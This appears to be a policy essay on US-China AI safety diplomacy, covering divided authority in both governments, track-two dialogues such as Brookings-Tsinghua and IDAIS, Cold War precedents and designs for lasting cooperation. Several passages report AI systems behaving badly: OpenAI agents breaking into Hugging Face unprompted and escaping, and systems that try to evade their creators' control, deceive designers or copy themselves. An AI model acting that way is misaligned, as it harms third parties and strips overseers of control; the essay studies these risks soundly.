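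The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, is the closest thing the country has to an agency that controls AI releases. Companies must register generative AI services with it and submit security assessments of their largest models. The Los Angeles Times credits China with a release process like the one Washington is now building. But the regulator mainly controls information, and its head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. A model could comply with its rules on political content and still be good at designing a pathogen.

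The Chinese institutes that study such dangers cannot block a release. In February 2025 several of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that sometimes acts as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Some of its members run tests, but the network does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

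China's security ministries and armed forces have strong technical staff and publish little, so one of them could be testing frontier models in secret. Secret testing would do little for a dialogue, however, because American officials would not know whom to invite. A dialogue could still start from China's official list of dangers, a framework that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

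Responsibility for AI is also divided on the American side. CAISI knows the most about testing but cannot stop a release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. The National Security Agency has more influence, but few governments would send an intelligence agency to a first round of talks. The Energy Department's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in top-secret facilities since April 2024. They include the weapons laboratories whose exchanges with China ended in 1999, so the institutions with the worst history of contact with China employ some of the Americans best qualified to discuss AI and nuclear weapons.

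Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, companies, universities and safety groups have much of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Asia Society uses the same phrase for a gap inside each government, between agencies that can test models and agencies that can give orders. Better coordination among agencies might close that gap but not the one Xiao describes.

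The Hugging Face break-in shows how both could slow a warning. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped until the victim alerted it. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might have asked the Treasury about it, and Treasury officials would have had to find someone in government who could question OpenAI's engineers. Meanwhile, the company would have been trying to work out what had happened.

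### How far the talks depend on Xi

The Chinese officials who meet Americans do not control most of the bodies in the table. The foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the planning agency or the army, and it relies on outside experts for technical advice. The commerce ministry has power over trade, but stronger bodies can overrule it.

Xi has also divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Vice Premier He Lifeng handles trade talks with Washington, Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, helps lead the party commissions on national security and the internet. If He Lifeng promised that Chinese laboratories would report incidents, he would need help from ministries that answer to his colleagues. Only Xi has authority over all of them, which may be why Beijing had still not chosen its delegates two months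 after he agreed to the dialogue.

The advice Xi receives about AI therefore matters a great deal. In September his minister of state security warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking in Xi's government. Xi could share this fear and still choose to manage the technology at home. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, agreed that the party would dislike an AI it could not control, but thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution.

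Xi faces no election, so a change of government is less likely to undo his promises than those of a US administration. But an arrangement that depends on his attention can stall when he turns to something else, and few officials below him can safely revive it on their own.

### What the two presidents' relationship is worth

Every official step on AI in 2026 came from a meeting between Trump and Xi or from preparations for one. Their relationship speeds up decisions that bureaucracies could otherwise argue over for months. Chim Lee told CNA that Beijing also sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. Guo thought the tariff truce would not have lasted into January 2027 without talks between the two sides.

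CNA reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. He meant to reassure Xi, but the remark also shows that the arrangement depends on both men staying in power. Guo said that when the Treasury and the Commerce Department disagreed publicly over chip controls, the Chinese no longer knew whom they could talk to. Lower-level officials could have kept working during such a dispute if the dialogue had given them named counterparts and a schedule.

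The personal tie between the two leaders also tempts them to leave their understandings unwritten, as they did with the one on military AI. A future American official would have no agreed text to consult.

For now, the leaders' relationship probably helps the talks more than it hurts them, because almost nobody else in Washington with the power to start a dialogue was trying to. The drawbacks come later, since William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship between the countries once the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump's term ends two years after that.

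## Unofficial expert dialogues: which survived, and whether they mattered

American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI between May 2024 and September 2026. During those 28 months, experts from Brookings and Tsinghua met at least three times, and leading computer scientists from both countries signed three joint statements on the dangers of AI.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (Brookings, 2025) that by 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. Trust was very low, and the two sides had little contact on AI. He and his colleagues feared that each country would misread the other's plans and drift into a conflict neither wanted. They also had in mind the precedent of nuclear weapons, where useful norms had first emerged between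 two powers and then spread.

In July 2019 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) included a session on AI in its annual peace forum. Afterward Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the two teams held their first round of talks that October. They had completed nine rounds by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), and 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

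Neither government funds the dialogue. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The teams met online during the pandemic, and the dialogue continued through Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the balloon crisis and two changes of American president. It was not among the channels China closed in August 2022.

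Politics may still have slowed the dialogue. Up to early 2024, the rounds came six or seven months apart on average. Nearly 40 people met in Munich in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), but the next round came nine months later, in a year when the two governments were fighting over trade. It opened in Dubai on 15 November, about two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan. The following round came only three months later. The timing could be a coincidence, though Xiao Qian, who has taken part from the start, told Brookings that new sanctions make the dialogue harder to hold.

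The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood the subject, and Meserole thought the most valuable ones covered the ways AI systems fail. If American officers believe that Chinese officers have missed a danger and are rushing ahead, they have a reason to cut corners too. They lose that reason when a Chinese memo lists the same failures.

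The teams also played through crisis scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, wrote some in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and made sure nobody could tell which country the weapon belonged to. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and she found that each side's choice of topic revealed what it feared most.

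### A glossary with two sets of definitions

The best-known product of the dialogue is a glossary of AI terms used in national security. The Americans published theirs in August 2024, added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese team published its own. The teams wrote parallel definitions and did not try to merge them, though some accounts call the result a joint or common glossary. The American definitions borrow from government documents where possible but have no official standing.

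Some definitions in the American glossary would surprise even an English speaker. An "existential risk" is an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, though most people take the term to mean human extinction or something close to it. The same harm to 20% of a single nation's population is a "catastrophic risk". A Chinese official who translated the words correctly could still misjudge by billions the number of people harmed in the outcome the Americans had in mind.

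The glossary also defines "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. The two teams were still working on that term in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). The experts are further along in defining terms than the governments, which have not yet defined the "incidents" their own channel covers.

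### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The other prominent series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), brings together scientists more than former officials and includes participants from outside the US and China. Four scientists convened its first meeting in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023): Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

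The table draws on the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Some of the signatories | Main point of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four conveners; Max Tegmark (MIT) | Countries must coordinate research and rules to prevent unacceptable risks |
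| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; the head of Zhipu AI; ByteDance's head of research | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | AI safety is a "global public good"; states should prepare for emergencies together |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton; Fu Ying; Sam Bowman (Anthropic); Zhu Yibo (StepFun) | Some AI systems already try to evade their creators' control |
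| London, April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | States should jointly prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific. Under it, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. No system should seek undue power or give substantial help to someone designing weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other red lines.

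To enforce these lines, the signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs and to deny market access to developers in countries without adequate rules. They also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

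Neither government has adopted the red lines, and developers have since come close to crossing at least one of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Nobody has reported serious financial losses from the break-in, but the red line on cyberattacks concerns what a system is *able* to do.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 produced a more urgent statement than earlier meetings had. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had mostly treated extreme risks as a matter for the future, whereas this one described deception and evasion in existing systems. The signatories asked for proof of safety from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Bengio joined remotely, according to Gu's *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025).

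The London meeting opened on 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. It was held at the Royal Society, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities previously limited to states.

### Company meetings and other dialogues

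In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, convened the meetings, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Such contact has probably become harder since the 2026 disputes over Mythos and distillation.

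Participants in a dialogue on military AI met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play from this series in which one imaginary country's weapon kills another country's pilot because its algorithm failed. The players realized that in a tense period nobody would believe the death was an accident. A government could make its case only if it had tested the weapon thoroughly and been open about how it worked, so the group began drafting standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

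Other dialogues have covered AI as one of several subjects or run alongside the AI talks. Carnegie and Tsinghua discussed AI online on 3 April 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025), the day after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. That October, shortly before the Busan truce, former officials and experts met in Guizhou province, China, for the 15th annual round of a security dialogue, NCUSCR reports. At a workshop on 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI. Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes the workshop and cites a notice from Fudan.

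The number of unofficial expert dialogues grew between 2023 and January 2025, according to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

### Why the talks keep going

Private money is probably the most important reason some unofficial dialogues survived. A foundation does not have to justify to Congress paying for Americans to meet Chinese experts, and the sums are small. The Packard Foundation, for instance, gave $300,000 toward IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

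An older unofficial dialogue, on nuclear weapons, relied on American government funding. American and Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers had been meeting for about two decades when the talks stalled in 2019, after the Trump administration withdrew that funding, Reuters reported in June 2024. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which had private funders, began the same year the nuclear talks stopped. The nuclear talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. Chinese participants assured the Americans there that China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan, because they were convinced China could win a conventional war.

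Funding cannot fully explain why the nuclear talks closed, because the pandemic also kept people apart and nuclear weapons are an especially sensitive subject. But the case shows that politics can disrupt a dialogue even when its participants hold no office. The talks were unofficial except for their funding, and they were closed for longer than any of the military channels that China suspended over Pelosi's visit.

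Governments also have less reason to close an unofficial dialogue. When Beijing cancels a Pentagon official's visit, Washington loses something it asked for. Banning Tsinghua professors from talks in Munich would hurt the Americans much less and would deprive Beijing of a source of information. Governments can also disown what is said in these talks, so an embarrassing proposal does no lasting damage.

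The talks do not have to produce a result. The two teams writing parallel AI glossaries can disagree about a word and publish both versions. The five recognized nuclear powers chose the harder task of agreeing on a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2022 after ten years of work. Xiao told Brookings that their success had encouraged the AI teams.

Many of the meetings take place in third countries, where neither side has to host a rival's delegation and no one needs an American or Chinese visa. This is useful but not essential, since Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou have all hosted unofficial talks. None of the five IDAIS meetings has been in the United States.

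Finally, the same people keep coming back. A new administration replaces its negotiators, but it does not choose who works at a think tank. Meserole credited dinners and private conversations with much of the trust between the teams, and thought the teams were lucky to have met in person before the pandemic forced them online. Xiao described a pool of about 30 Chinese experts who contribute to the work even when they do not attend.

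### What would count as influence

Evidence that experts kept meeting is much easier to find than evidence that governments acted differently as a result. A good case for crediting a dialogue with an official decision would show that the experts had the idea first, that it reached someone in government through them, and that it was distinctive enough that officials were unlikely to have picked it up elsewhere. The strongest evidence would be confirmation, from an official or a document, that the government would otherwise have done something else.

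The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is the usual example of success. In January 2025 Colin Kahl, who leads the American team and ran Pentagon policy under Biden, said that the experts had agreed on this principle and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed it. He did not quite say that the experts' agreement led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further in the same discussion and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

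Forrest's version cannot be right. The Americans published their glossary at the end of August 2024, and Biden and Xi made their statement on 16 November. According to Sullivan, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were already working on it in 2023.

Kahl's more careful version barely passes that test. Brookings reported the experts' agreement in April 2024, seven months before the presidents made theirs. The experts had presumably reached it in private earlier, perhaps before the official negotiation began, but the public record does not establish this. They did have a route into government, since each team included former senior officials.

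The idea was not distinctive, which weakens the case for the dialogues' influence. Washington had adopted the policy for its own weapons in 2022. In February 2024 the Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan suggested the same pledge to a reporter as an easy first step, calling it "not a huge sacrifice", according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). American officials therefore did not need a dialogue with Tsinghua to think of it. The experts could plausibly have mattered more in Beijing, which had no such public commitment, by reassuring officials that the proposal was not a trick, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed this.

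An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without track two talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met at Woodside in 2023. The participant argued that officials will not put a complicated subject in front of a president until they are comfortable with it, and that the experts had made them comfortable. This is a sensible account of how such talks could work, but AI would have been hard to avoid anyway. ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas that year, and both countries had attended the Bletchley summit two weeks before.

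*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders of IDAIS, as saying that many governments, including China's, used the IDAIS statements as a reference in writing policy. He gave no example. The evidence from Shanghai AI Lab is somewhat better. In July 2025 the lab co-hosted an IDAIS meeting and published a framework for managing the risks of its models. According to Concordia AI, which helped to write it, the framework sets red lines for self-replication, deception, hacking and help with biological and chemical weapons, and an accompanying report gives results from testing 18 leading models against them. Four of the five Beijing red lines cover much the same risks. Western companies had been publishing similar frameworks, so the lab could have drawn on those instead, but this was at least a change in what a Chinese institution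 did.

The incident channel of September 2026 may also reflect the dialogues' influence. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice in 2024, called for incident reporting and contingency plans. In July 2025 Concordia AI, Carnegie, Tsinghua's CISS and several Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Experts had therefore worked on the idea for at least two years when Washington proposed it to Beijing. But the proposal came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, so officials could easily have thought of a warning line without the experts.

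Governments can also influence the experts. At the Dubai round, the experts discussed AI and nuclear weapons by "building on the consensus" their presidents had reached in Lima, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). A presidential statement makes a subject safe for Chinese scholars to discuss. Experts and governments may agree because the experts chose topics on which they already knew their governments could agree.

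### What the Cold War record suggests

Supporters of unofficial talks often point to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, first met in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences continued throughout the Cold War and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Even after decades, and with access to some of the Soviet archives, historians still have mixed conclusions about what the conferences achieved.

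In the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Americans wanted inspectors to visit Soviet territory to check that suspicious tremors were not underground explosions, but the Soviets saw inspectors as spies. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that would record tremors without anyone present. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy that December. This is an unusually clear case of an idea passing from an expert meeting to a head of government. But the two leaders could not agree on how many inspections would still be necessary. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, so it did not need the stations.

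Pugwash had a better outcome on missile defense. At its meetings in the mid-1960s, American scientists argued that a missile shield would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet participants mostly disagreed at first, as did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defenses. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists who changed their minds through these contacts and then argued for limits in Moscow. Soviet leaders also had other good reasons to want a limit, since a shield would be expensive and the United States might build one too.

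Evangelista also found that foreign ideas had trouble getting into a centralized state like the Soviet Union, but could change policy quickly once they reached the leader. In China, only Xi has authority over all the bodies that deal with AI, so a scientist who persuaded him could achieve more than one who persuaded an American president with a hostile Congress. Some scientists have had access to members of the Communist Party's Politburo. Hinton and Yao met one of them, Chen Jining, in Shanghai in July 2025. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned publicly in July that self-improving systems could escape human control.

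China's own history with Pugwash is less encouraging. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first meeting in 1957, but China withdrew after 1960 as its relations with Moscow broke down, and did not return until 1985. Gordon Barrett recounts this in *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (2022) and shows how closely the state directed its scientists' contacts abroad. The conferences continued without China, but a dialogue between only two countries would have ended when one withdrew.

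### Access, independence and a shrinking pool

Skeptics doubt that the American experts still have contacts in government. The participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that good track two dialogues work through former officials who debrief their old colleagues over a beer. This stops working when the presidency changes hands, because most of those colleagues leave too, as Kahl's did in January 2025. Li argues in China Focus that the people in Washington who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI largely belong to separate professional circles.

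The Chinese participants, by contrast, have close ties to the state, so an American who hears one of them call for red lines cannot easily tell whether it is a personal conviction or a message from Beijing. Fu Ying represented her government for decades. Wei Kai, who signed the Shanghai statement, works at an academy that advises the state on AI policy and standards. According to Concordia AI, an official of China's planning agency confirmed in 2025 that institutions had set up the country's AI safety association "with the support of the government".

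A dialogue can still have influence if its Chinese participants follow official instructions. A message from Beijing is worth hearing, and a well-connected participant can carry an American idea back to people with power. The instructions matter more when the dialogue claims to have found a consensus among experts, because the Chinese participants' agreement would not show what they themselves think.

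The dialogues also carry a risk of espionage. The unnamed participant assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, because a spy's report would get American arguments to Beijing faster. That attitude is reasonable when the discussion is about principles, but not when someone describes in detail how to test a model's hacking skills.

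Meanwhile, fewer people may be able to attend. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet had become "increasingly limited". She reported that some worry that taking part could make future travel harder or cause political and regulatory trouble for their employers, but she did not say which government they feared. An American company has to consider how Congress would view its contacts with China, and the Chinese institute that hosted the IDAIS meeting in Beijing is on the US trade blacklist. The risks are probably greatest for engineers at frontier laboratories, who also have the most to contribute.

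Few experts are able to attend. Organizers know little about other dialogues and keep inviting the same leading Chinese experts to discuss the same topics, according to Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*. This overlap makes the number of dialogues less impressive, and a single Chinese decision to stop certain professors from traveling could damage several dialogues at once.

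In a July 2026 conversation for Brookings, Edelman and Hass defended track two dialogues against skeptics. They argued that the dialogues are useful for producing ideas that governments can disown, rather than for providing access, and that progress comes in jumps. Edelman compared them to a United Nations cybersecurity group he had served on, whose experts proposed common understandings that governments could then reject.

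The comparison makes track two look a little better than it should, because governments choose the members of the UN group and tend to listen to people they have chosen. The reply is almost impossible to test. If governments can use an idea and deny its origin, an influential dialogue will be hard to tell from one with no influence, and if progress comes in jumps, a run of fruitless meetings is never a reason to stop. Edelman and Hass may well be right, since the historians of Pugwash needed decades to find the evidence they have, but a funder deciding whether to pay for another round has little to go on except the participants' word.

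### The dialogues nobody remembers

The claim that unofficial dialogues outlast official ones is based on the dialogues people know about, which are mostly the ones that lasted. Brookings publishes a page for each new round of its dialogue, but nobody announces that a workshop has lapsed because a university co-host stopped answering emails.

Studying only the dialogues that survived can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose American and Chinese institutions started 20 dialogues in 2019, and each had a 30% chance of ending in any given year for reasons unrelated to how the organizers ran it. After seven years, one or two would probably still be meeting. A writer who found that these had private money, neutral venues and loyal participants might conclude that those features explained their survival, even if the dialogues that ended had them too.

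The record of official channels includes failures as well as successes, because China announces it when it closes one. Comparing that record with a handful of thriving unofficial dialogues exaggerates how much better the unofficial ones have survived. A fair comparison would need a list of every dialogue that began in a given year, and none seems to exist. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew lessons for organizers from comparable past events, but past events that left a record are also a biased sample. Heide went on to run the organization behind IDAIS.

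The interrupted nuclear dialogue is a useful case partly because it is one of the few failures that reporters noticed, and they noticed it only because the talks resumed. It suggests that at least one of the supposed secrets of lasting dialogues, independence from government money, helps them survive. The evidence for the others is weaker. Meeting in a third country did not matter much in Guizhou, and the nuclear talks that stopped also involved patient, deniable discussion among people who knew each other.

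## Designs meant to make cooperation last

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, specialists in both countries published proposals for what the talks should do. Most of these specialists assumed that the two countries would keep competing. They disagreed about how much to ask of two governments that do not trust each other.

### Five proposals

MacCarthy and Schonander propose modest talks in which technical experts from government agencies would meet often to compare how they assess and reduce a few dangers, such as hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two governments would not trade concessions or try to agree on shared norms. Red lines could come later, once repeated contact had restored a minimum of trust. The two writers also want Washington not to use the talks to press China over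 open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold its companies back.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the US think tank R Street, also favors talks without a signed agreement. It warns that finance ministries may want binding commitments to present as achievements after a summit, and that these could slow American companies while a competitor kept going.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would take precautions because its own security requires them, whatever the other does. Talks would help each side learn better methods and see what the other is doing. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win.

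Sheehan does not expect officials to believe each other's promises. A Chinese official who claims to be testing for some danger may be lying, but detailed questions usually reveal whether his side has thought about it. Sheehan concedes that such questions test competence better than will, since a well-informed government can still decide to do nothing. He would refuse a deal in which Beijing offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because he thinks reluctant safety work would achieve little.

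Xiao would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which require less trust than a treaty, and gradually develop them into a formal crisis mechanism. An earlier essay, *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), helps explain the modest start. In it, Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Xiao also suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable kinds of AI-enabled hacking and of infrastructure that both sides would leave alone.

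Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, proposes that the governments define red lines as part of a crisis mechanism. MacCarthy and Schonander report that his lines would cover hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, stolen models and use by non-state actors. Officials who receive a warning could use the lines to judge whether it matters. MacCarthy and Schonander think this proposal is too much to hope for in the next phase.

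McGuire makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to eventually limit what both countries' AI can do. He wants tighter chip controls first because he thinks Beijing will refuse such limits as long as it believes it can catch up. Writing before the May summit, he put the American lead at eight months and argued that the controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He thinks the two alternatives are worse: loosening the controls and hoping for good faith, or waiting for a disaster that frightens Beijing into cooperating.

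McGuire considers an agreement impossible to verify today, but expects that a larger lead would make China fear detection by superior American models. This is a weak point in the plan, because a better model can sift evidence faster but cannot find a hidden data center that has left no evidence. A two-year lead would also give Washington less reason to limit itself. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split among specialists over the plan's premise, with some thinking talks need tighter controls and others thinking they need looser ones.

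### How each design would fare under pressure

The table estimates how each design would respond to four likely shocks, judging by what happened to earlier channels.

| Design | Taiwan crisis | New export controls | Suspected breach | New US president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Meetings may stop | Continues, with complaints | Almost nothing to breach | Lapses if nobody schedules a meeting |
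| Parallel precautions | Precautions continue; talks may stop | Continue, unless the race speeds up | Each side keeps its own precautions | President can cancel the American ones |
| Contact points | Most useful, but may go unanswered | Stay open but stop growing | Can carry questions | Survive if career staff run them |
| Red lines | Stay on paper; consultations may stop | Stay on paper unless China links them to chips | Argument over facts and blame | Successor can ignore them |
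| Limits on capability | A suspension could free both sides to race | Could wreck an agreement already in force | Either side may resume racing | Successor can withdraw |

China has often halted meetings with the US over Taiwan, so whether cooperation lasts depends heavily on what stays in place when meetings stop. Under Sheehan's design, each country would still have its own rules and tests. But domestic politics can undo those rules, as happened when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements for AI companies.

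Less demanding designs would generally be more likely to last, but they would also do less to restrain either country. If the two countries only held exchanges on testing, a company in either could still release a dangerous model without breaking any promise. McGuire's limits would prevent that if they worked, but because they would constrain both governments, each would be tempted to cheat and quick to suspect the other of cheating.

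Even modest arrangements can fail, though. Under the repeated-game condition, an arrangement's survival depends on how much a government gains by breaking it compared with what the arrangement is worth to that government. Officials may abandon a harmless meeting simply because it does nothing for them. The most promising designs prevent something that endangers both sides and benefits neither very much, roughly as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did in 1972.

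### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at close range, and some ships collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, during a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev.

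The rules govern how ships and aircraft behave, and neither country gave up ships or weapons under them. Ships must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and must not hinder the other navy's formations. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each navy gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping, and the two navies exchange information about collisions through naval attachés.

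The two countries also take turns hosting an annual meeting where naval officers review the agreement. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, held in Washington in 1973. Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation to forget about collecting secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed its flight, but Weinel told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of his stay. The review led to a protocol that extended the agreement to merchant ships.

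Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the Incidents at Sea agreement six times in about a week around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) explains why it went ahead. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, warned that a postponement might let the Soviets claim a breach and demand a new negotiation. He also said the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County* incidents.

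The Americans went to Moscow but declined lavish outings to show their displeasure at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not taken part in it.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, Flight 007. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese efforts to recover the wreckage. Washington protested through the agreement's procedure, and the interference stopped, according to the admiral in charge of the US Pacific Fleet. At the 1984 review, an American delegate found the Soviets eager to repair the damage.

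The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. American and Russian officers met in Washington in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), and in Moscow in May 2021, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021).

Winkler writes that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the drop, and much of his evidence comes from American officers who were proud of their work. The episodes of 1980 and 1983 are stronger evidence, because the procedure worked even though relations were terrible. One American delegate thought the Soviet Navy also valued the prestige of dealing directly with the US Navy, which gave it a reason to protect the meetings from politicians.

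### What carries over to AI

The 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China lacks the kind of rules for ships and aircraft that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted in their 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. After Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) called the 1998 agreement evidently inadequate and suggested something closer to the 1972 one.

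Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless use the 1998 agreement as a model for a standing body on AI incidents. The body would define terms, share information, set up warning procedures and review incidents afterward. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain talks that are regular, narrow and useful to both. After China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022, they resumed only after 20 months, so the 1972 reviews are a better example of talks that continue through a crisis.

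An AI agreement could borrow the annual review, run by people who understand the subject and have their own reasons to keep it going. It could also make the review the place to raise complaints, which would give a government with a grievance a reason to attend. Cifrino's argument worked because staying away would have hurt the Americans.

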